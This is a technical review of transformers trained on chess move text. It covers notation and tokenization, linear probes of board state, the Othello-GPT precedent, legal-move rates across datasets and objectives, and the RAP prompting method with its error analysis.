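# Linear probes for piece positions and legal moves in transformers trained on chess notation

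## Chess records, next-token models and probes

Chess players record their games as short lines of text, and online chess sites have published millions of these records. Since about 2020, researchers have used them to train language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next symbol in a text. The training includes no picture of a board and no list of rules, but a model trained on enough games produces legal moves nearly every time. Whether a move is legal depends on where the pieces are, which the text never gives directly, so researchers want to know whether these models compute the position as they process the moves. Much of the evidence comes from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict what is on each square from the numbers inside the model at some point in its computation.

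### How a game becomes text

Most collections of chess games use PGN (Portable Game Notation). Every square has a name made of a letter for its column, a to h, and a digit for its row, 1 to 8, counted from White's side. Under the format's specification, *PGN-Standard*, a move consists of a letter for the moving piece (K, Q, R, B, or N for a knight) and the square it lands on. Pawns get no letter. Here are three moves by each player:

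`1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.d4 h6`

Chess programs exchange moves in a different form, which belongs to a protocol called the Universal Chess Interface, or UCI. Meyer-Kahlen (2004), in *Extension of the UCI protocol*, gives the format: the starting square followed by the ending square, with no piece named. The same six moves become:

`e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6`

Either line leads to this position, with White's pieces in capitals, Black's in lower case and dots for empty squares:

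```
8  r . b q k b n r
7  p p p p . p p .
6  . . n . . . . p
5  . . . . p . . .
4  . . . P P . . .
3  . . . . . N . .
2  P P P . . P P P
1  R N B Q K B . R
   a b c d e f g h
```

Six moves have changed twelve squares. The other 52, including those holding both queens and all four rooks, are unchanged from the starting position, which the text never gives. The moves also need interpreting. White has two knights, and "Nf3" must refer to the one on g1 because the one on b1 cannot reach f3. "g1f3" gives the starting square, but a reader has to remember that a knight was there. That is easy on move two but much harder on move forty, when the piece on g1 may have passed through several other squares to get there.

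*PGN-Standard* contains an example that shows how a move's notation depends on the rest of the board. If White has knights on c3 and g1 and both can move to an empty e2, the writer adds a letter to distinguish them, giving "Nce2" or "Nge2". But if White's king is on e1, a black bishop is on b4 and d2 is empty, the c3 knight can't move because that would expose the king to the bishop. Only the g1 knight can go to e2, so the move is written "Ne2", and anyone who has lost track of the bishop can't tell which knight moved.

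PGN and UCI don't explicitly record every change to the board. Castling moves both a king and a rook, but PGN writes kingside castling as "O-O", which names no squares, and UCI writes White's kingside castling as "e1g1", which gives only the king's move. In an en passant capture, a pawn takes an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares to stand beside it, and neither notation gives the captured pawn's square. FIDE's *Appendix C. Algebraic Notation*, part of the international chess federation's rules, accepts a longer notation that gives both the piece and its starting square, as in "Ng1f3", but PGN's export format always uses the short one.

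The board state is the contents of all 64 squares. Legal moves depend on slightly more than this. For example, a king that has moved may not castle, even if it has returned to its original square. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) use the full game state, which also includes whose turn it is, the remaining castling rights, any available en passant capture and two move counters.

### What the model computes

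The models are decoder-only transformers, the type of network used in the GPT series. Before training, a program splits the text into units called tokens. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, treated each square name in UCI as one token, so "g1f3" became "g1" and "f3". Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, fed PGN to the model one character at a time, with a vocabulary of 32 characters.

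The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in Karvonen's models). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 8 or 16 in that case. Each layer does two things. Its attention heads collect information from the vectors at the current and earlier positions in the text, never from later ones, and add the result to the current vector. Then a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes the vector at each position separately and adds its own output. If *x* is the vector entering a layer at some position, the vector leaving it is

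*x*′ = *x* + *a* + *m*

where *a* is what the attention heads contribute and *m* is what the MLP contributes. This running sum is the residual stream. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, take the description from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and draw a useful consequence from it: any linear function of the stream splits into separate contributions from each earlier component. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

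The network's weights start out random. During training, the network assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually came next, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce a penalty of −log *p*. The penalty has no term for squares, pieces or legality. On any single example, probability assigned to an illegal move raises the penalty as much as the same probability assigned to a legal move the player did not choose. If the network develops a board representation, it does so because the representation helps with prediction.

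### What a linear probe is

A probe is a separate classifier that takes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as input. For chess, a researcher runs the model over thousands of games and saves the residual-stream vector from a chosen layer at chosen points in the text. A chess program replays the same games and records what is on every square at those points. The researcher trains the probe on these pairs of vectors and board states, then tests it on games not used in training.

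A square can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour, which makes 13 possibilities. A linear probe has a list of weights for each possibility, with one weight for every number in the vector. For each list, it multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products, then it picks the possibility with the highest total. One can picture each list as a direction in a 512-dimensional space, with the total measuring how far the model's vector extends that way.

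A linear probe is useful because it can compute very little by itself. The board state is not a linear function of the moves, as Karvonen points out, so a linear probe cannot work it out from the moves alone. If the probe classifies the squares correctly, the model's own layers have already done the non-linear computation. A non-linear probe, usually a two-layer network, can recover information that is not linearly encoded, but it can also do some of the computation itself, which makes its successes harder to interpret. Neither kind of probe can establish that the model uses the information when it picks a move. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the moves change too.

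### A board, or the statistics of move text

The chess experiments are part of a wider argument about whether language models' fluent output comes from "surface statistics", which *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes as a long list of correlations with no causal model of the process behind the text. In chess, for example, "Nc6" is a common reply to "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and a rook that the record has not mentioned is probably still in its corner. A model that relied on enough of these regularities would do well in many ordinary games but fail in unusual ones. A model that tracked the board could apply the same rules in both. A model could also represent the board accurately and still rely on shortcuts for some of its moves.

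This is very hard to settle with ordinary prose, because nobody can write down the exact state of the world that a paragraph describes. Toshniwal and colleagues proposed chess because the true state is known at every point, each move changes it in exactly one way, and a program can check whether a predicted move is legal. They also describe what a model must do to play legally. In the position above, it has to infer that White is to move, represent where all the pieces are, select a white piece that can move, and give it a permitted destination. Failures are therefore informative. For example, a model that continued the record with "Bg2" would be putting White's bishop on a square occupied by White's own pawn.

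Walker and Lyons add that chess has a fixed starting position, no noise and no hidden outside influences, so nearly all the difficulty is in integrating the history of moves correctly. But they caution that human games are a small and highly structured part of legal play, so good results on them may come partly from memorised openings and familiar arrangements of pieces.

### The Othello precedent

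Toshniwal and colleagues judged their models by the predicted moves and did not examine the activations. Li and colleagues then examined activations in a model of a simpler game, Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must enclose at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the mover's own, and the enclosed discs change colour. Discs never move to another tile. Each tile is empty, black or white, whereas a chess square has 13 possible states.

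Their model, Othello-GPT, had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each playable tile. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction on new games was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained network. To test for memorisation, they trained another version on games that left out one of the four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of all possible games. On test games it had not seen in training, this version's error rate was only 0.02%.

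Linear probes that classified each tile as black, white or empty got at least 20% of tiles wrong at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% error of probes on a randomly initialised network. Non-linear probes reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues then altered the activations until the non-linear probe's output for one tile changed to a different disc. The model's predictions shifted to fit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left alone. They concluded that the model used a non-linear representation of the board.

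Nanda and colleagues found a simpler account of the same model. When they labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% when the labels were black and white.

The choice of labels matters because a linear probe can add multiples of two variables but cannot multiply them together. Let *m* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *s* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black exactly when *m* × *s* = +1, and as long as *m* and *s* vary independently, neither one alone helps predict the product. A non-linear probe can do the multiplication, which is Nanda's guess about how the earlier probes had succeeded. The 75% accuracy is also consistent with this account, because about 53% of the tiles in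 Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty tile and guessed all the colours would score about 76%.

Later work suggests that the Othello result extends to other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven different language models on the game and concluded that all of them learned the board layout.

The successes of 2022 and 2023, however, came from the model trained on random games. Li and colleagues had trained another on games between human players, using two online collections of 132,921 and 7,605 games and holding back a fifth of the total for validation. That model's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best non-linear probe applied to it misread 9.4% of tiles. This was much worse than the result for the random-game model, but far better than the roughly 25% that non-linear probes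 misread on an untrained network. Nanda and colleagues report linear results only for the random-game model, and Karvonen says the same techniques worked poorly on the human-game model.

One possible reason was that the human collection was far smaller than the set of 20 million random games. Another was that human players choose moves to win, so their games cover a narrow range of positions and reward a model for predicting strategy as well as legality. If the second reason was the main one, the Othello finding might generalize poorly to models trained on data that people produce. In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, a blog post that preceded the paper, Karvonen called this a major caveat, noting that nobody can generate computer code by sampling uniformly from all possible programs.

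Chess could separate the two explanations because records of human games are available in enormous numbers. Karvonen suspected that the size of the dataset was the cause and downloaded 16 million games from the chess site Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the larger of the two Othello collections. Linear probes did recover the board from models trained on those games, and editing the activations changed the models' moves. Researchers still dispute how much a chess model's moves depend on the board that a probe recovers. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports evidence that the causal link between the two is weak.

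## Training a model on move text and measuring its legal-move rate

The simplest test of a chess model is its legal-move rate, the share of its predicted moves that the rules allow in the true position. Several models trained since 2024 score above 99.5% on ordinary games. Readers need to know how the researchers split the text into tokens, which games they used and what they trained the model to predict in order to interpret such a figure.

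### Characters, squares and whole moves

Karvonen's vocabulary of 32 characters keeps the model small. A standard tokenizer has 50,257 tokens, each with its own vector, and Karvonen estimates that not using one saved 25 million parameters, as many as the smaller of the two models has in total. The smaller vocabulary has little downside, because a standard tokenizer splits PGN into pieces only slightly longer than one character.

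The UCI vocabulary of Toshniwal and colleagues has 77 tokens: the 64 squares, six piece letters, four symbols for the piece a pawn becomes on promotion, and three special markers. They preferred UCI because it lets a researcher ask about a particular piece. In PGN, a "B" at the start of a move could refer to either bishop, whereas "f1" in UCI identifies one of them. However, the model has to keep track of which piece is on that square.

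UCI also gives shorter sequences. Karvonen's Lichess data works out at about 400 characters per game, while a version of the same collection in square tokens averages 143 tokens per game. Length matters because a transformer has a fixed input limit, which for Karvonen's model is 1,023 characters, or about 92 moves by each player. In longer games, the input no longer includes the opening moves, so some of the information needed to work out the position is missing.

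A third option is to give every possible move its own token. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, do this with 1,970 output tokens. Their models choose a move in a single prediction, while a UCI model must predict two or three tokens correctly and a character model often more. The legal-move rate counts complete moves, so unlike accuracy per token, it allows a rough comparison across notations.

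### Human, engine and random games

Human games are plentiful and resemble the data that language models usually learn from. But they give the model no way to distinguish illegal moves from terrible ones, since good players make neither. Many also end by resignation, agreement or loss on time, so the training data contains relatively few checkmates. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity report that 70% of their Lichess games end in one of these ways, as do 94% of their games from Millionbase, a collection of high-quality games.

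Researchers can control how engine games are generated. Karvonen had Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, play White in millions of games against versions of itself set to different strengths. In the copy of this dataset that Balogh and Jelasity used, every game continues until it ends under the rules of chess.

A program can also generate games by choosing uniformly among the legal moves at each turn. The play has no strategic value, but how often a move appears in a given position depends only on whether it is legal. Random games also reach positions that almost never occur in human games. Balogh and Jelasity included random games partly because the Othello results described earlier favoured them.

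### The move played or every legal move

Balogh and Jelasity compared the standard next-token objective, with its penalty of −log *p* on the token played, with a uniform objective that spreads the target evenly over all the legal continuations. If *W* is the set of tokens that can legally come next, the penalty becomes

−(1/|*W*|) Σ log *p*(*a*), summed over every *a* in *W*

In the position after 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.d4 h6, shown in the previous section, White has legal moves from 13 squares, so the uniform target gives each starting square a probability of 1/13. If the starting square is f1, the bishop there can reach five squares, and each gets 1/5. If White actually played the bishop to b5, the next-token target gives all the probability to f1 and then all of it to b5. The uniform target spreads probability evenly over the legal tokens at each step, but this doesn't make all moves equally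 likely. The rook on h1 can only go to g1, so that move gets 1/13, while each bishop move from f1 gets 1/65.

The uniform objective separates legality from strategy, but it requires a chess program to list the legal tokens after every prefix. These labels in effect give the model the rules, so its legal-move rate doesn't show what a model can learn from game records alone. The model is also worse at predicting human moves. On Lichess games its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it spreads its probability across, was 5.9, compared with 2.2 for the next-token model.

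### Legal-move rates on ordinary games

To measure the rate, a researcher gives the model the first part of a game that was not in its training data, has it complete the next move, and uses a chess program to check whether that move is legal in the actual position. The test is informative only if the model can produce illegal moves. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess transformer whose software scores only the legal moves, so every move it plays is legal regardless of what the network has learned.

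Karvonen trained both models on the Lichess games for 600,000 steps of 100 sequences each, or about 61 billion characters and nine passes through the data. The 8-layer model, with 25 million parameters, took 72 hours to train on one consumer graphics card and reached a legal-move rate of 99.6%. The 16-layer model, with 50 million parameters, reached 99.8%. A 16-layer model trained on the Stockfish games reached 99.7%, and untrained networks scored 0%.

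In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer model on UCI notation, with a single pass through 94 million Lichess games played in June 2023. They tested it on games from 2013, excluding any that also appeared in the training set, and 99.9% of its recommended moves were legal. The notation, architecture and amount of data all differ from Karvonen's, so the small improvement can't be credited to any one of them.

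Balogh and Jelasity ran a more controlled experiment, training 24 models with the same architecture (12 layers and 86 million parameters) on six datasets in UCI notation. They trained four models on each dataset, using each of the two objectives with and without a joint probe, a board classifier trained together with the model. Legal-move rates across the 24 models ranged from 94.65% to 99.98%. The table gives the rates for the 12 models without joint probes, each tested on 10,000 new games. "Moves" counts each player's moves separately.

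| Training data | Games | Moves | Next-token objective | Uniform objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 500,000 | 48 million | 96.34% | 95.39% |
| Random | 2 million | 194 million | 99.14% | 98.62% |
| Random | 10 million | 969 million | 99.86% | 99.85% |
| Millionbase | 500,000 | 37 million | 96.40% | 96.71% |
| Stockfish | 8 million | 642 million | 99.77% | 99.91% |
| Lichess | 16 million | 1,138 million | 99.85% | 99.98% |

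The amount of data makes the largest difference. With random games and the next-token objective, illegal moves fall from 3.66% with 500,000 games to 0.86% with 2 million and 0.14% with 10 million. However, every model made three passes through its dataset, so the model with 10 million games also had 20 times as much training as the one with 500,000. The table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from more varied games and how much from longer training.

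In *Watching a Language Model Learning Chess*, Stöckl (2021) trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on datasets of roughly 100,000, 577,000 and 2.16 million Lichess games, and counted how many legal moves they produced before the first illegal one. For the same training time, models trained on more games generally did better, while model size had no such clear effect. The usual measures of a language model were misleading, since accuracy at predicting moves rose fastest with the smallest dataset, yet the models trained on it were the worst at making legal moves.

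Model size probably matters below some point. A blog post, *An investigation into how a honey bee-sized neural network learns* (2026), describes a model with under a million parameters, trained on a million Lichess games, that produced a legal move at the first attempt 85.9% of the time. It had fewer parameters than Karvonen's models but was also trained on fewer games, so this is only weak evidence about size.

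The choice of objective matters mainly for games played to win. On Lichess data, the uniform objective cut the illegal-move rate from 0.15% to 0.02%. On random games it brought no real gain, and it did slightly worse with the two smaller datasets. This is expected, because the next move in a random game is drawn at random from the legal ones, so a model trained with the ordinary objective already learns something close to the full set of legal moves.

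The model trained on 500,000 random games and the one trained on 500,000 Millionbase games were each tested on their own kind of game, and random play produces stranger positions. Their nearly equal figures therefore don't show that they know the rules equally well.

### Are the models copying games?

A model could score well by reproducing games from its training set. Karvonen checked for this by searching the training data for a random sample of 100 games. By the tenth turn (20 individual moves), each game differed from every game in the training data.

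Finding no matches in 100 games rules out copying whole games as the explanation for the legal-move rate. The share of copied games is unlikely to be above 3%, and a model that makes legal moves well past the tenth turn must be doing something other than looking up the whole sequence. The check is less informative about memorized fragments, such as openings and common replies. Because it searches for identical sequences, it would also miss a familiar position reached through a different order of moves.

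Removing a whole class of positions from the training data is a stricter test, like the Othello experiment that left out one opening move. Marosi and Antal trained models on games without any checks. They then tested the models on pairs of positions with check, where one move was legal only in the first position and another only in the second. A model whose predictions did not depend on the board could not rank the legal move higher in both positions. The smallest model trained without checks, with 9.7 million parameters, ranked the legal move higher in both positions for 65% of pairs, and one with 163 million did so for 78%, compared with 93% to 97% for models trained on ordinary games. The models trained without checks could not have memorised replies to check, so they must have applied something they learned about piece positions from games without checks.

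### What an average rate leaves untested

A rate of 99.8% per move is less impressive over a whole game. Suppose the model plays one side of a game that lasts 40 moves, and that its errors are independent. The chance of at least one illegal move is

1 − 0.998⁴⁰ ≈ 0.077

or about one game in 13. If the model plays both sides, it makes 80 moves and the chance rises to about 15%. At 99.98% the one-sided figure is 0.8%, and at 96.3% it is 78%.

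At a legal-move rate of 99.8%, a model makes an average of 0.08 illegal moves per 40 moves, however the errors are distributed, so no more than 8% of games in which it makes 40 moves can contain one. Errors are probably not independent, since some positions are harder than others. If they cluster in the same games, fewer games contain an illegal move and some contain several.

Whether illegal moves cluster in certain positions matters for judging what the model has learned. If a fraction *e* of all moves is illegal, and one kind of position makes up a fraction *f* of the test, the error rate in those positions can be as high as *e*/*f*. The player to move is in check in about 7% of Marosi and Antal's positions, so a model with an overall legal-move rate of 96.5% could make an illegal move half the time when in check and play only legal moves everywhere else. Marosi and Antal also trained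 a model on ordinary games but excluded moves made in check from its training objective. When in check, it put 48% of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a normally trained model.

At a legal-move rate of 99.8%, the same calculation shows that a model makes illegal moves in at most about 3% of positions where the side to move is in check. The limit is much looser for rarer events. Davis and colleagues found that most of their model's illegal moves came immediately after a pawn promotion. Promotion tokens make up about one token in a thousand, or one move in 500, so an overall error rate of 0.1% could include an illegal move after as many as half of all promotions.

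The legal-move rate also depends on how a model chooses its moves. Besides checking their model's top choice, Davis and colleagues added up the probability it gave to all legal tokens at points within the first 35 tokens of a game. The average was 0.9969. Sampling from these probabilities would produce an illegal token about once in 320 tokens, or once in 160 moves, several times more often than the model's 99.9% rate implies.

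A test on ordinary games covers only the positions those games reach. Stöckl also started models from positions that followed ten random moves, and they made only a few legal moves on average before an illegal one. Those models had far less data than recent ones, but a high score on familiar games can still hide differences between models. Walker and Lyons, who train their networks directly on the board state, found that accuracy on human games largely levelled off at about 18 million parameters, while accuracy on random games of the same length still differed between architectures at 43 million. Balogh and Jelasity call the legal-move rate a surface-level metric because even their models that scored above 99.9% made illegal moves when an opponent chose its moves to provoke them.

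## Reading the board by prompting, and randomly annotated piece types

A legal-move rate measures how often a model makes a mistake, but it doesn't identify which piece the model lost track of. Researchers can learn more by prompting the model about a particular piece. Toshniwal and colleagues introduced this method in the study that began this line of research, posted as a preprint in 2021 and published at the AAAI artificial-intelligence conference in 2022. They give the model part of a game plus one extra token, and treat its prediction for the next token as an answer about one piece. The prompt uses the same notation as the training games, so the method doesn't need a separately trained classifier, unlike the linear probes that later researchers used.

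### Asking where a piece can go

A UCI move consists of two square tokens, so a researcher can stop the text halfway through a move. Here are the six moves from the introduction, followed by the square of one of White's bishops:

`e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1`

The next token should be a square the bishop can reach: a6, b5, c4, d3 or e2. If the model predicts g1, the error is probably about which piece is on f1, because a bishop can't move sideways. If it predicts g2, the error is probably about White's pawn on that square, because the bishop could move there if the pawn were gone.

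Nothing in the prompt identifies the piece on f1 as a bishop. Its type follows from the starting position, since nothing has moved to or from f1. If the prompt ends with f3 instead, identifying the piece requires the earlier move g1f3 and the fact that a knight starts on g1. The legal destination squares are then d2, e5, g1, g5 and h4.

The model's answer to this kind of prompt, however, depends both on where the pieces are and on where players tend to move them. In Toshniwal and colleagues' example game, White played the bishop to b5. A model trained on human games learns to favour moves like that over legal but pointless ones. The researchers therefore wanted a way to ask where a piece is now without asking where it will move.

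### How RAP works

We can't test whether a model trained on plain UCI represents knight positions by ending the prompt with N and checking whether it outputs a knight's square. UCI uses piece letters only to mark promotions, and writes them in lowercase, so N never appears in the training data and the model can't learn to associate it with knights.

Toshniwal and colleagues solved this with randomly annotated piece type, or RAP. Before some of the moves in the training games, they insert the letter of the piece that is about to move. Each move gets a letter with a fixed probability *p*. For the moves `e2e4 e7e5 g1f3`, chance might select only the second one, which gives these tokens:

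`e2 e4 P e7 e5 g1 f3`

The training objective is still next-token prediction. After the P, the model has to predict e7, the square of the pawn that moves. Over many games it learns that the square after a piece letter holds a piece of that type. Most moves still have no letter, so the model also learns to continue games in plain UCI.

In the test, the game history contains no letters at all. The researcher adds a single letter at the end:

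`e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 N`

The correct answers are b1 and f3. The answer g1 is wrong because the knight has left that square, and c6 is wrong because the knight there is black and it is White's turn. Leaving piece letters out of the history makes the test harder because the model has to infer which piece made each move.

A low *p* gives the model little practice at answering, but a high one makes the training games too unlike the unannotated games in the test. Toshniwal and colleagues tried 5%, 15%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and chose the value with the lowest perplexity on separate games, ignoring any probability the model gave to piece letters. The best value was 25% for their two smaller training sets and 15% for the largest. Games averaged about 75 moves, counting each player's moves separately, so 15% means roughly 11 letters per game. At 100% the perplexity was so high that they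 left it off their graph, as one would expect for a model trained only on moves with letters.

They also trained models on a notation they call "always piece type", or AP, which puts a letter before every move in both training and testing. RAP at 100% uses the same training data but omits the letters in testing. AP models serve as a reference point because the move history they are given includes the type of every piece that has moved.

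RAP also made the models better at predicting ordinary games without letters. With 15,000 training games, perplexity per move fell from 23.6 to 15.9. With 50,000 it fell from 11.6 to 10.4, and with 200,000 it fell only from 7.7 to 7.4. The letters seem to supply information that a model can otherwise get from more games.

### The four tasks

Toshniwal and colleagues defined two tasks about ending squares and two about starting squares. In each pair, one task is about the piece the player moved next, and the other is about a different piece, or type of piece, that could legally have moved. All the examples follow the six moves above.

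| Task | Token added to the game | Example | Move played | Legal answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-Actual | Square of the piece that moved next | f1 | b5 | a6, b5, c4, d3, e2 |
| End-Other | Square of another piece that could move | f3 | – | d2, e5, g1, g5, h4 |
| Start-Actual | Letter of the piece that moved next | B | f1 | c1, f1 |
| Start-Other | Letter of another type that could move | N | – | b1, f3 |

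Exact accuracy is the share of prompts where the model's most probable token matches the move played. Legal accuracy counts any legal answer as correct. R-precision is the share of the model's *R* most probable tokens that are legal, where *R* is the number of legal answers to the prompt. For the bishop on f1, *R* is 5. If the model's top five tokens were b5, c4, e2, d3 and g2, its R-precision would be 80% because g2 is illegal, though legal accuracy would still count its first choice, b5, as correct.

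The starting-square tasks still require some knowledge of the rules. After the same six moves, the only correct answer to R is h1, because a knight and a pawn block White's other rook on a1.

Toshniwal and colleagues trained their main models, 12-layer transformers with 85 million parameters, from scratch on 15,000, 50,000 or 200,000 games from the Millionbase collection. Training took less than a day on one consumer graphics card, even with the largest set. They tested the models on 1,000 positions from other games, each reached after 51 to 100 individual moves, and made sure none of these move sequences appeared in the training data. They left out prompts about pawns, whose moves are fairly limited.

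### How accurate the answers were

The table gives legal accuracy for the piece the player moved. In this comparison, only models trained with RAP can complete the starting-square prompts, because the training data for the plain UCI models did not include the piece-type letters.

| Training games | Starting square, RAP | Ending square, plain UCI | Ending square, RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 91.3% | 74.0% | 88.4% |
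| 50,000 | 98.2% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| 200,000 | 100.0% | 97.7% | 97.0% |

With 200,000 games, the RAP model named a correct starting square for all 1,000 prompts. A model with a true error rate above about 0.3% would be unlikely to get them all right. Its R-precision was also 100%, so when two pieces of the same type could move, it ranked both their squares above every other token. For piece types that the player did not move, legal accuracy was 99.6%.

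Exact accuracy on starting squares was lower, at 91.8%, but this mostly measures how well the model predicts the player's choice. Picking at random from the correct squares would score 86.0%, because a player often has only one piece of a given type that can move. The model trained on 15,000 games scored below this, at 78.8%, because it sometimes named a square with no suitable piece.

The ending-square figures measure a different task from the legal-move rates in the previous section. The prompt already gives the square of a piece that can legally move, so the model only has to supply the ending square.

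RAP raised legal accuracy on ending squares by 14.4 percentage points with 15,000 games and by 2 points with 50,000. With 200,000 games, the RAP model did worse than the plain one by seven prompts in 1,000, which could easily be chance. It was better at matching the move played (54.7% against 52.0%) and at moving other pieces legally (93.1% against 91.9%). RAP probably makes little difference to legality once a model has this much data.

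Strategy clearly affects the ending-square results. The plain model trained on 200,000 games had a legal accuracy of 97.7% but an R-precision of only 85.6%, because training on human games does little to make a model rank every legal move highly. Toshniwal and colleagues give the same explanation for its lower accuracy on pieces the player did not move, some of which had no sensible move. Kings, whose moves are more likely to be illegal, also made up 32% of the End-Other prompts, compared with 13% of the End-Actual prompts.

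A larger model helped only when there was enough data. Increasing the depth to 24 layers and widening the vectors reduced legal accuracy on ending squares from 74.0% to 67.8% with 15,000 games, but raised it from 97.7% to 98.2% with 200,000.

### Kinds of illegal prediction

Toshniwal (2022), in *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, a doctoral thesis that retells the chess study, divides the illegal ending squares into four classes:

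- A syntax error is a move that the piece on the starting square can never make, such as f1 to g1 for a bishop.
- Path obstruction means that the piece does move that way, but another piece prevents it. With the pawn on g2, the bishop on f1 can't go to g2 or h3.
- A pseudo-legal move follows the piece's own rules but leaves the player's king in check.
- An unreachable square is one that no kind of piece could reach, such as c2 from f1. Each model made fewer than five of these errors.

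The next table counts the other three classes in the 1,000 End-Actual prompts.

| Training games | Notation | Syntax | Path obstruction | King left in check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | Plain UCI | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 15,000 | RAP | 20 | 58 | 38 |
| 15,000 | AP | 1 | 99 | 29 |
| 50,000 | Plain UCI | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 50,000 | RAP | 3 | 30 | 18 |
| 50,000 | AP | 0 | 36 | 17 |
| 200,000 | Plain UCI | 1 | 10 | 12 |
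| 200,000 | RAP | 0 | 19 | 11 |
| 200,000 | AP | 0 | 13 | 5 |

With 15,000 games, RAP cut syntax errors from 168 to 20 and left the other error classes almost unchanged. Path obstruction errors rose from 48 to 58, probably because RAP produced many more predictions that suit the piece, and only those can count as obstructed. Among those predictions, the obstructed share was 5.8% without RAP and 5.9% with it.

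So the letters helped the model identify the piece that was moving, but did little to help it account for the other pieces. This is even clearer with the AP model, which made just one syntax error after 15,000 games but about twice as many obstructed moves as the plain model.

More training games reduced every kind of error, but by different amounts. In the plain models, syntax errors fell from 168 to 1, while path obstructions fell from 48 to 10 and moves that left the king in check fell from 40 to 12. Toshniwal attributes the difference to the fact that a syntax error concerns one piece, whereas a blocked path or a check depends on several, all of which the model has to locate from the move history. In a path error, the model may have the wrong location for the blocking piece, or it may not have fully learned that pieces block each other. Obstructed moves were longer on average than legal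 ones, and 17 of the 26 obstructed moves in the End-Other task were by rooks.

The risk of leaving the king in check was highest when the king was already in check and the prompt named another piece. In those positions, the plain model trained on 200,000 games made this error in 7 of 26 End-Actual prompts and 16 of 33 End-Other prompts. In one example, Black's queen had one legal move, blocking the check on c7, but the model moved it to c6. King moves were the other main source of errors. When the king was not in check and the prompt named it, the model moved it onto an attacked square in 4 of 101 End-Actual prompts and 31 of 296 End-Other prompts. Those 31 cases were most of the 49 errors of this type in the End-Other task. When the king was not in check and the prompt named another piece, the model made no such errors in 835 End-Actual prompts and 619 End-Other prompts. The prompts name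 only pieces that can legally move, so they never include a piece that must stay in place to protect the king.

Few of the prompts had the king in check, but a later experiment also suggests that a model can learn one kind of reply to check without learning another. Marosi and Antal took a small model trained on games without checks and trained it further on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which no piece can block. The probability it gave to legal moves rose from 0.57 to 0.90 in new positions with knight checks, but fell from 0.39 to 0.35 in positions where every legal reply was a block. When they trained the model on blocks instead, the probability in the block positions rose to 0.89.

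### Limiting what the model can look back at

A network that kept an accurate record of the full game state could ignore the earlier moves, but a transformer doesn't have to keep such a record because it can look back at those moves. Toshniwal and colleagues tested how much access to the earlier moves matters by training other networks on the same plain UCI games.

One was the same transformer with attention limited to the latest 50 tokens, or 25 moves. Two others, Reformer and Performer, use cheaper approximations of full attention. The last was an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network that processes tokens in order and stores what it needs from the past in a state of fixed size. These are the legal accuracies on the End-Actual task:

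| Network | 15,000 games | 50,000 games | 200,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 74.0% | 92.9% | 97.7% |
| Latest 50 tokens | 69.5% | 86.0% | 95.8% |
| Reformer | 71.0% | 86.4% | 88.0% |
| Performer | 65.4% | 89.2% | 95.8% |
| LSTM | 60.2% | 73.8% | 93.4% |

Full attention did best with every training set, and Toshniwal and colleagues concluded that high performance depends on access to the whole game. The limited transformer can still get information from the opening moves indirectly. Each layer can pass information forward by up to 49 positions, so 12 layers can carry it across any game in the test. The limited transformer's lower accuracy suggests that relaying information this way is harder to learn than looking it up directly.

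At 200,000 games, the published results for the 50-token model and Performer are identical on all five measures. The figures for the 50-token model may be a copying error, because the thesis also lists 42 illegal predictions by Performer, which matches Performer's published 95.8%. The 50,000-game results are a safer basis for comparison.

The comparisons with the other networks aren't equal either. The LSTMs had 24 to 32 million parameters, compared with the transformer's 85 million, and were only 4.3 points behind with 200,000 games. Reformer's training loss began to rise after a couple of passes through the largest set, so its 88.0% may reflect the training procedure more than its form of attention. The results don't show that recurrent networks are generally worse at tracking a board, and in 2026 Walker and Lyons found that newer ones beat a transformer at small model sizes.

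### The limits of prompting

Toshniwal added the ending-square task to BIG-bench, a shared collection of tests for language models. *ChessGPT* (2023) used the task to test models trained on chess data. For example, the correct answers to the prompt `f2f4 d7d5 g1` are f3 and h3.

Each prompt covers only a small part of the board, because it asks about the pieces of the player to move. The opponent's pieces matter only when they block a path or give check. *ChessGPT* therefore also includes a task where the model writes out the whole position. This task was much harder for the two comparison models, whose answers had similarity scores below 10%, but the models trained on chess data did well.

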